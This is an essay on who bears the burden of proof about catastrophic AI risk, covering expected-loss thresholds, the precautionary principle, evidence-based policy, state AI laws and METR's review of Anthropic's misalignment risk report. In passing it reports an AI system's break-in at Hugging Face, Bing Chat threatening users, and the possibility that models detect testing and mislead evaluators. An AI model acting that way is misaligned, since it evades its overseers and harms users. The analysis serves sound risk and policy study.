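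Hempel also held that value judgments can't count as evidence for or against a hypothesis. A chemical doesn't become more poisonous because more people drink it. Similarly, that eight billion people could die is a reason to act on weaker evidence, but not a reason to think AI is likely to kill them.

Other philosophers, including Ernan McMullin, have replied that scientists should report what they find and let the people who use the findings worry about the consequences. Douglas answers that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, and that scientists make many judgments in their work that no official sees. For AI, the two views can be partly reconciled. A researcher who says that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent, and explains why, owes no more evidence than a colleague who says 20 percent. But if he also says that people should stop talking about the risk, he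 is giving advice and has to consider what would happen if he were wrong.

### Price's argument

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses these ideas to argue that the people who dismiss AI catastrophe carry the heavier burden. He was once academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not a neutral party. He was provoked by *Nature*'s editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and he expanded an earlier reply that he had written with Matthew Connolly. His argument has roughly four steps:

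1. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. Some leading AI scientists warn of a failure that could kill everyone.
3. Wrongly ignoring this danger would therefore be far worse than wrongly worrying about it.
4. So anyone who wants to set the concern aside must show that it is extremely improbable, and *Nature*'s editors did not have the expertise to do that.

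Price thinks people neglect the first step because it has no slogan like "correlation is not causation", so he offers his paper's title as one. The principle is hard to dispute, but it is weaker than it sounds, because many responses fall between ignoring a danger and reorganizing the economy around it.

The second step depends on whom we should trust. Price advises listening to experts, expecting them to bring unwelcome news, and discounting attacks on their motives unless those attacks bear on their credibility. He counts *Nature*'s remark that the fear helps technology companies among the attacks to discount. That is fair when the warning comes from a university scientist such as Stuart Russell, but less fair when it comes from an executive, whose financial interest does affect their credibility.

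Price concedes that there are "major figures on both sides", but his principle applies even if the worried experts are probably wrong. Suppose you are 90 percent confident in the experts who see no danger at all and 10 percent confident in those who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. Your own estimate should then be 1 percent. To get it down to one in a million, you would have to be 99.999 percent sure that the worried experts were wrong. Few people have grounds to be that sure about a new technology, and this is the best reason to accept Price's conclusion that the bar for setting the concern aside is "exceedingly high".

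Price is less convincing when he suggests how safe AI should be. Commercial airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he proposes this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Neither developers nor critics could show that a system met this standard. It is reasonable as a level below which we may stop thinking about the danger, but as a condition for building AI it would amount to a ban, which Price doesn't argue for. He recommends that people who work on present harms cooperate with people who work on distant ones.

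### What the Challenger case supports

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the boosters, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The night before the launch, he and four colleagues argued against it for hours. Thiokol's managers agreed with them at first, but gave in after a NASA official asked whether he was supposed to wait until April.

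The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Solid-fuel rockets had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, and Feynman thought that even with special care engineers could probably not get the failure rate down to 1 in 1,000. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost with their crews, which is close to the rate the engineers had estimated.

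The managers had treated earlier successes as proof of safety. On one flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way into a seal. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so the managers said they had "a safety factor of three." Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. The erosion showed that something was happening that the designers had not expected and did not understand, so nobody could know whether it would be worse next time. He compared the managers' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

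People who are relaxed about AI can make the same mistake if they argue that no earlier model caused a catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face resembles the damaged seal, because a system did something its developers had tried to prevent and nobody died. The comparison is imperfect because Boisjoly could explain exactly how a failed seal would destroy the shuttle, while experts still disagree about how a break-in by a more capable model would lead to mass death.

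Challenger was also an easy case. Boisjoly wanted NASA to wait for a warmer day, and NASA would have lost very little by doing so. He did not ask it to give up the shuttle, and when NASA resumed flights in 1988, its astronauts knowingly accepted a substantial risk. The case shows that managers should have had to prove the launch was safe before rejecting such a minor delay. It is much weaker evidence about who should have had to prove what if the engineers had wanted to end the program. The AI case is more troubling in one respect, though, because the people at risk have not volunteered, as the astronauts had.

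### The action threshold

Price does not say how improbable a danger must be before we can ignore it, but we can work this out for any particular precaution. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution, and L the loss that the catastrophe would cause. Let C be the cost of the precaution, and r the fraction of the expected loss that it removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. The precaution reduces it by prL, so it is worth taking if prL is greater than C. Dividing both sides by rL gives the condition:

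p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a given precaution is worth its cost. The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, which is Price's principle in another form. It also rises with the cost of the precaution and falls with its effectiveness, two factors his principle leaves out.

If, for illustration, the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and we value each life at $1 million, the loss L is $8 quadrillion. A precaution that removed 10 percent of the danger would be worth $800 trillion if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. If the precaution cost $100 billion, the action threshold, meaning the probability of catastrophe above which it is worth taking, would be $100 billion divided by $800 trillion, or 0.0125 percent. If it cost $10 trillion, somewhat less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year, the threshold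 would be 1.25 percent.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent, a typical figure in one group of skeptical forecasters, should support the $100 billion measure and oppose the $10 trillion one. His estimate is almost ten times the threshold for the first and about a tenth of the threshold for the second. An opponent of the $100 billion measure would have to persuade him that the danger is much smaller than he thinks or the measure much less effective, while a supporter of the $10 trillion measure would have to persuade him that the danger is about ten times larger. Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends on the proposal.

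The result is just as sensitive to how well the precaution works:

| Share of the danger removed | Threshold at a cost of $100 billion | Threshold at a cost of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 0.125% | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.25% | never worthwhile |

If the cheaper measure removed only 1 percent of the danger, the skeptic's 0.12 percent estimate would be slightly too low to justify it. People argue much more about the probability of catastrophe than about how much a given law would change it, though a tenfold error in either has the same effect on the result.

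The threshold also depends on the size of the catastrophe. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be 80 times less deadly than extinction, so the threshold for a $100 billion measure that removed 10 percent of the danger would be 80 times higher, or 1 percent. But many people would also count the loss of all future generations, which would lower every threshold in the table by an amount that depends on how much those generations matter.

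The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this calculation more carefully in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies commonly value an American life at $10 million or more when they set safety rules. At $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to ordinary consumption is the product of three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, how large the risk is, and how much a remaining lifetime is worth compared with a year's consumption. His cautious starting values are that a 1 percent rise in spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent, the risk is 1 percent, and a remaining lifetime is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives a ratio of 1.8 percent, so the country should spend a little under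 2 percent of its output on reducing the danger.

With his full set of baseline assumptions, the answer rises to 15.8 percent of output. It is at least 1 percent in most of the cases he tries, even when he gives no weight to future generations. He finds that spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. His weakest assumption is about how effective the spending would be. He assumes that at most half the danger can be removed, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that. Nobody knows whether this is right. If aligning a superintelligence requires an idea that no one has had, doubling the budget may achieve very little.

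### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

As L grows, the formula's threshold approaches zero, so a large enough disaster could justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the disaster was. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fantastic reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can raise the promised reward until the expected gain is worth more than the wallet. If you would still refuse, you don't think multiplying probabilities by stakes is always a good guide.

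Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry, and gives two replies. The first is that we have to rely on experts to tell serious warnings from absurd ones. The second is that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The second reply works against anyone who accepts those probabilities, but not against people who think the estimates have no sound basis, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, because a mugger can also claim that his promise has a 10 percent chance of coming true.

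A better reply is that the calculation doesn't depend on the features that make the mugging absurd. It counts only people now alive, which limits L, and its threshold for the cheaper measure is about 1 in 8,000. People routinely insure their homes against risks of that size. The objection does apply to anyone who justifies acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance by counting the vast number of people who might someday live in other galaxies.

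People faced a similar choice when physicists were preparing to start a new particle collider near Geneva, which some feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) values each life at $5 million, multiplies by the world's population, and finds that the result looks "extremely unfavorable" for such projects. With 6.8 billion people, the possible loss would be $34 quadrillion. If abandoning the collider would have wasted $10 billion, it would still have been worthwhile if the probability of disaster was above about 1 in 3.4 million.

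Physicists could meet even this burden because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, the Moon and much denser stars for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider could produce, and these bodies are still there. Skeptics about AI have no comparable natural experiment, so they cannot dismiss the danger in the way physicists dismissed the black hole, though the lack of such an experiment is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

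### The cost of waiting

A precaution that delays something valuable has a drawback beyond its expense. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, now gives this drawback great weight. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them, including aging.

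In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they can expect to live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, developing it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

Few people would accept such a gamble, and the model leaves out several of their reasons, such as the value of future generations and the possibility that a thousandth year of life matters less than a fiftieth. The figure also depends heavily on the promised cure for aging. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would make the acceptable risk 33 percent. Bostrom also considers more complicated models in which safety research reduces the danger over time. In many of them, it is best to develop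 the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who wants much more restraint than the companies have shown, calls this kind of acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

Economists also get widely different answers. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10 percent a year. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, the answer is 33 percent. If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster than that, the answer is 2 percent or less. But it rises to about 25 percent if AI also halves death rates, because people care more about whether they die than about whether cancer or AI kills them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to develop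 AI that can replace all human labor if the extinction risk can't be reduced to zero. They can reverse this result only by assuming no limit to how much well-being a person can gain from growing richer.

These answers put the acceptable risk anywhere from almost zero to 97 percent, and most of the disagreement is about how much a long or rich life is worth. High stakes cannot settle the matter because they are present on both sides, and rejecting even a small chance of extinction ignores the patients AI might save.

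The lives lost by waiting are a weaker objection to a short delay. Even if AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, about 62 million people, or 0.8 percent of those alive, would die during a year's delay. The delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, such as from 10 percent to 9. Whether another year of research would achieve that is an open question, but it is much narrower than the question of whether AI should exist.

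### Precautions that make things worse

So far r has been positive, meaning that the precaution helps at least a little. But the precaution may also do harm, which would make r negative. In that case, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the precaution, and the case against it gets stronger as the danger increases.

OpenAI and then Anthropic were each founded partly as a precaution against a less careful competitor. If these companies sped up the AI race more than they made it safer, the precautions increased the danger. A future pause could also increase it if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on.

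Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could make an eventual AI failure worse. They compare such measures to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is only four feet off the ground, and the chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, so she would fall from a greater height. Similarly, if a serious AI failure is certain, and failures become worse as AI becomes more powerful, then a measure that postpones the first failure also makes it more destructive.

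They consider three replies. Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, preventing any serious failure. Other measures might limit the damage if one occurs. Or the wider benefits of safety measures might outweigh the harm of a worse first failure. They doubt all three, mainly because safety requires precision from fallible people, and almost any careless use of great power can do harm.

The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. If the climber has a fair chance of reaching the top, the chalk may save her life. Even if she is sure to fall eventually, the argument counts only against measures that postpone failure, not against a net. For AI, the net would include stockpiling vaccines or protecting power grids. The argument also gives some support to people who would rather slow the growth of AI's power than make each new model a little more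 reliable.

Price's principle doesn't protect against this kind of mistake, because it is about how seriously to take a danger, not what to do next. People who propose a precaution still have to show that it would probably help. High stakes make that burden heavier, since a harmful precaution does the most damage when the danger is real.

### The precautionary principle

Critics of Price might accuse him of reviving the precautionary principle, which has appeared in at least fourteen international documents. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) distinguishes weaker and stronger versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists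 issued in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Sunstein calls the strong version of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. A government that followed it could neither allow superintelligence, which might kill everyone, nor ban it, since people might then die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. He thinks the principle seems helpful only because people attend to some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to overlook how likely a frightening outcome is.

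This is a serious objection to the view that AI companies must prove their products harmless before anything else happens. It has little force against Price's principle, because that principle is a matter of degree and the formula for the action threshold includes the costs that the strong version ignores. Sunstein himself agrees that spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster makes sense, and gives the example of the large sums governments spend on preventing terrorism. The Rio version, which mentions cost-effectiveness, is close to a verbal statement of the formula.

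When nobody can say how likely a disaster is, some people favor the maximin rule, which tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare calls AI "a prime example" of a technology that governments should regulate in this way. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, has defended the rule when three conditions hold: we have no reliable probabilities, we care little about what we would give up by following the rule, and we can hardly accept the worst outcome. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

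Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that anyone can say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10 percent or 60. But he points out that eliminating the worst outcomes would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Gardiner's second condition therefore fails if the proposal is to stop AI altogether. It may hold for a measure such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which costs little and leaves the benefits of AI intact. Defenders of maximin also seldom address the possibility that the worst outcome is equally bad whichever option we choose, since an engineered plague could still destroy a world without advanced AI.

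Sunstein's other suggestion is more useful. Regulators who don't know the probability of a catastrophe can sometimes establish that a measure is worthwhile across the whole plausible range. If a legislator believes only that the chance is between 0.1 and 20 percent, the $100 billion measure in the worked example is worthwhile throughout that range. The $10 trillion measure isn't worthwhile throughout it, so she would need a better estimate before voting for it.

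A measure that passes this method's threshold is better than nothing, but the money might still save more lives elsewhere. Sunstein illustrates this limit by imagining a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. Spending $100 billion on each of a thousand would use up most of the world's output for a year.

### Stating priors instead of assigning burdens

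Some people who argue about AI online would rather drop the phrase "burden of proof". They complain that it lets one side avoid making an argument. It can also hide an assumption about which earlier cases AI resembles. Someone who puts the burden on those who want to pause AI may see AI as one more useful technology, while someone who puts the burden on developers may see AI as an approaching asteroid. These critics would rather each side state and defend its prior, as Karnofsky did.

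Stating priors instead of arguing over who has the burden of proof would improve most of the arguments between skeptics and people who expect catastrophe, including the dispute over which claims are extraordinary. It would not replace burdens entirely. A prior is a belief about the world, and two people who share one may still want different things done, as two doctors might agree that a patient has a 1 percent chance of a heart attack but disagree about keeping him in the hospital. A legislature also needs to know what happens if the argument is never settled. Companies may keep building more powerful AI until the law changes, so the current default favors the skeptics.

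The two ways of speaking are compatible if people state a probability of catastrophe, a proposal and an estimate of what the proposal would achieve. Someone whose probability is far above the threshold for action can fairly ask the proposal's opponents for strong evidence, and someone whose probability is far below the threshold can fairly ask the same of its supporters.

### Investigation, cheap precautions and a halt

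People who accept Price's argument often fail to distinguish between three conclusions: that the danger deserves investigation, that governments have a duty to take cheap precautions against it, and that development should stop. These conclusions require very different amounts of evidence.

The argument establishes the first. If a $1 billion research program removed only a thousandth of the danger, then with the same values as before, it would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.0125 percent, about a tenth of the skeptic's figure. Research may also show that the danger is smaller than people feared, which would spare everyone expensive precautions. To justify doing no research at all, a critic would need good reasons to put the probability well below 1 in 10,000, and would have to be very confident in them.

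It also supports cheap precautions, provided there is some evidence that they work. Price is right that people who oppose such precautions should have to explain why. They can do so by showing that a particular measure would be useless or harmful, without proving that AI is safe. That is much easier than what Price asks of people who would ignore the danger, and supporters of AI safety laws sometimes overlook the difference.

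The argument does not show that development should stop. A halt would be expensive and hard to enforce, and it would delay whatever good AI might do. Suppose it would cost $100 trillion, including the cost of that delay, and would halve the danger. It would then be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were above 2.5 percent, so the skeptic should oppose it. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10 percent, should support it if he accepts the other numbers, and so should the median AI researcher in the survey Bengio cites, who said 5 percent. But supporters would then have to defend those probabilities and the belief that a halt would work.

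The heavy burden that Price describes therefore falls on fewer people than his supporters tend to think. A critic needs only ordinary evidence to say that a forecast of extinction by 2030 is inflated, or that executives profit from repeating it. He takes on the heavier burden if he also says that nobody needs to check whether the danger is real.

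## What developers and regulators should have to show before acting

When evidence about a new AI model's safety is poor, the legal burden of proof determines whether the company can release it. The company must keep the model off the market if the law requires it to show first that the model is safe, but can go ahead if a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous before stopping it.

### Making developers show that their systems are safe

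In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, where he says it lies for the makers of any other product. He wants them to establish that a system is safe at release and for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns in the meantime. He also suggests an "FDA for algorithms", modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

Some people who work on testing AI models make a narrower proposal, that the developer supply evidence of a model's safety and a government body review it. They worry about a habit of presuming a model safe if a small team of outside testers finds nothing wrong. Such a team may have had little time or access, so finding nothing may mean very little.

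Drug law is the usual model for putting the burden of proof on developers. In 1937 more than a hundred Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical without testing the mixture for safety. No law required such a test until the next year, when Congress made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Aircraft makers also need a certificate before an airline can carry passengers in a new design, and builders usually need an inspector's approval before anyone moves in.

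These rules work because people broadly agree on the tests. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, and doctors can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. Even so, critics accuse the FDA of keeping good medicines from people who needed them. If AI could cure diseases, as its developers hope, delaying it could also lead to deaths, whereas excessive caution in aviation mostly costs money. Drugs are therefore a fairer comparison than aviation, which people who want developers to carry the burden of proof sometimes prefer to cite.

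### Whether anyone could meet the burden

Yampolskiy admits he is asking for a great deal. He compares it to showing that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, which nobody can do, and thinks the best we can hope for is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". If so, no developer could satisfy his rule, which would amount to a ban on advanced AI. He might accept that, since he also suggests considering a temporary moratorium on research into human-level AI. But a ban has a much higher action threshold than a testing requirement, so anyone who wants one should argue for it openly.

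One can rescue the rule by asking for strong evidence instead of proof. A drug company, for example, shows that its product's benefits outweigh the side effects for people with a certain illness, not that the product is harmless. But nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has good aims or has merely learned to pass the tests. A regulator who wrote one of those tests into law could make this worse by giving every company a reason to train for it.

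People also object that the same rule would have stifled earlier technologies. In 1900 nobody could have shown that cars would be safe, and cars have since killed tens of millions of people, yet few people today wish they had been banned. In a cruder version, which Stuart Russell collected from AI researchers and Yampolskiy repeats, horses are stronger than people and nobody worries about proving them safe. But people have kept horses for thousands of years and know roughly how much harm a horse can do. Cars had no such record, but each accident killed only a few people, and governments could add speed limits and seat belts as deaths mounted.

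The objection is therefore a good one against a rule that covers every AI product, but it is weak against a rule limited to models that might cause a catastrophe. A problem with the narrower rule is that deciding which models it covers already takes evidence about what they can do.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain how its own platform could fail, what would prevent each failure, and why anyone should believe that. The regulator doesn't give the operator a list of tests to pass. This approach suits AI because it doesn't require everyone to agree on the tests in advance.

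A developer whose model might have harmful aims could argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Each claim needs its own evidence. Tests of hacking ability, for example, provide very little evidence about what a model would try to do. Separating the claims lets a reviewer see which ones the conclusion depends on and challenge the weakest.

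The developer also has to say what level of risk counts as "safe enough," but it only has to show that the model meets that level "for a stated use." A company might be able to make a good case for letting its own engineers use a model under supervision, but not for selling the model to the public.

A safety case can still be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod's long record meant it was safe. A developer that has already decided to release a model may be tempted to write a safety case that assumes the model is safe. Whether safety cases help therefore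 depends on who reviews them and what happens when a reviewer isn't convinced.

### The demand for evidence of harm first

Others would put the burden on regulators. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk, he wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to urge him to reject the bill, citing a lack of scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, wants no new rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with ordinary computers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements to argue against them.

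They also quote a 2024 article by seventeen academics, among them Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who think risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before legislators adopt policies that commit them heavily. This position is more moderate than Casado's, because it allows light or reversible rules on weaker evidence. There is also a good reason for it, since a legislature acting in ignorance may regulate the wrong thing. If Congress had spent 2023 writing strict rules against a wave of AI election manipulation, for example, it would have prepared for something that didn't happen.

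Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, and a danger that has never occurred leaves no record.

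A company may even have reason not to look for evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a possible defect in an email, since an opposing lawyer could later show it to a jury. If regulators can act only on evidence of harm, and finding that evidence would hurt the company able to find it, the evidence may never appear. Judge Weeramantry put the burden of proof on whoever controls the facts for the same reason.

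### What tobacco and fossil fuels show

Casper and colleagues quote several statements and ask readers to guess who made them. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress, which was considering tobacco, that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer wrote in a 1990 paper against action on climate change that the science is "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Lofgren's letter about AI resembles these statements. Casper and colleagues end with S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against the company's campaign and called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

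The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The doctor was asking for evidence that existed, whereas the evidence that AI will cause mass deaths is still mostly argument and small incidents. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also cases where the danger turned out to be real. People have used the same words about dangers that didn't exist, and historians of denial seldom write about those.

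Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen academics had ties to AI companies that their article didn't list. Joelle Pineau was a vice president at Meta, and Li had co-founded a start-up. Readers should have known about these ties, which make the academics less credible, but their argument about regulating in ignorance doesn't depend on their credibility.

### Rules that produce evidence

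The paper's most useful idea is the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that a government's ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules give the government information it lacks.

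The history of saccharin supports them, although they don't mention it. In 1977, the FDA proposed banning the sweetener after it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and ordered warning labels and more research instead. Scientists later found that saccharin caused cancer in rats through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The process rule gave scientists time to investigate, and in this case their findings favored the industry.

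Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for rules of this kind. Developers of the most capable models would have to register them, assess their risks, have an outsider do the same, report serious incidents and document how to shut a model down. Governments would protect whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine of the goals, and the United States had met one by setting up an AI safety institute. No government they examined had met the goal of letting courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', which would give each company a reason not to be the most careless.

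Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering a model practically negligible. That seems right, but outside assessments and continuous monitoring cost more, and Andreessen's complaint about fixed costs applies if a law covers small companies. A more serious problem is that none of their fifteen goals establishes what a government should do with the evidence it collects. They say that legislators will decide. Legislators may, but they would still have to argue over how much evidence is enough, even with better documents.

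Newsom's veto led to a partial agreement between the two camps. He asked Li and two others to advise the state, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. They defend evidence-based policy, but define evidence to include "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", such as simulations and the history of other industries. They explain that one can insist on randomized trials in medicine, but the science of testing AI is too immature for that. Because the evidence is so limited, they recommend a "trust but verify" approach, with policies that generate more evidence, including published safety information, outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm.

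This is close to what Casper and colleagues had requested four months earlier. It is also the best defense of the evidence-first view, because it answers the complaint that people who demand evidence never help to produce any. The camps still disagree about how much a government may do before that evidence arrives, and Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill.

### What three state laws require

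Three states have since passed laws of roughly this kind for the largest AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe their main duties:

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
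| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

In December 2026, only California's law is in force. The duties in the table require a developer to explain its precautions, disclose when something has gone wrong and, in Illinois, let an outsider check. None requires it to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, so a company could meet them all and still release a model that most experts considered too dangerous.

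The frameworks may restrain companies a little, since a company that breaks a published promise is easier to sue or shame. But each company writes its own framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who says the company drew up a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. If an audit only checks whether a company followed its own framework, the company can pass by promising little. Much therefore depends on how officials apply these laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices to influence AI policy well beyond the state.

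In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. In November, he proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and slower development at the frontier. Congress has done little so far, though Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this may change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

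### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has already tried something like a safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Holden Karnofsky was one of the four main contributors, and Hubinger helped review the argument internally. In August 2026 the company published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). According to a blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. A company that didn't have to write such a report might never have disclosed the gap.

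The strongest of the eight claims in the part on misalignment is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected harmful aims that affect their behavior everywhere. Anthropic gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their behavior. It rates such aims only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone. Independent grounds can together support a stronger conclusion, but these may share a weakness. A model that could tell when people were testing it might have misled researchers both this year and in earlier years. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

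On October 20, METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangers from advanced AI, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from an internal version of Anthropic's report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but the reviewers say it did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

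These judgments are compatible because they answer different questions. An engineer who has to inspect an old bridge but can't get underneath it may still guess that it is safe, because it carries only bicycles, which are light. She would be right to say so, but she would also be right to refuse to certify that the beams are sound, because she hasn't seen them.

Jurkovic and colleagues reasoned in much the same way. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In safety-case terms, they accepted that the models couldn't cause a catastrophe, but they left the claim that the models wouldn't try largely unproven.

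An assurance that depends on a model's limited capabilities stops being valid as models improve. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model has a 20 percent chance of having seriously harmful aims, and that a model with such aims has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.02 percent. If the next model is equally likely to have such aims but is capable enough to succeed one time in ten, the risk is 2 percent, a hundred times higher, even though the developers made no new mistakes in training.

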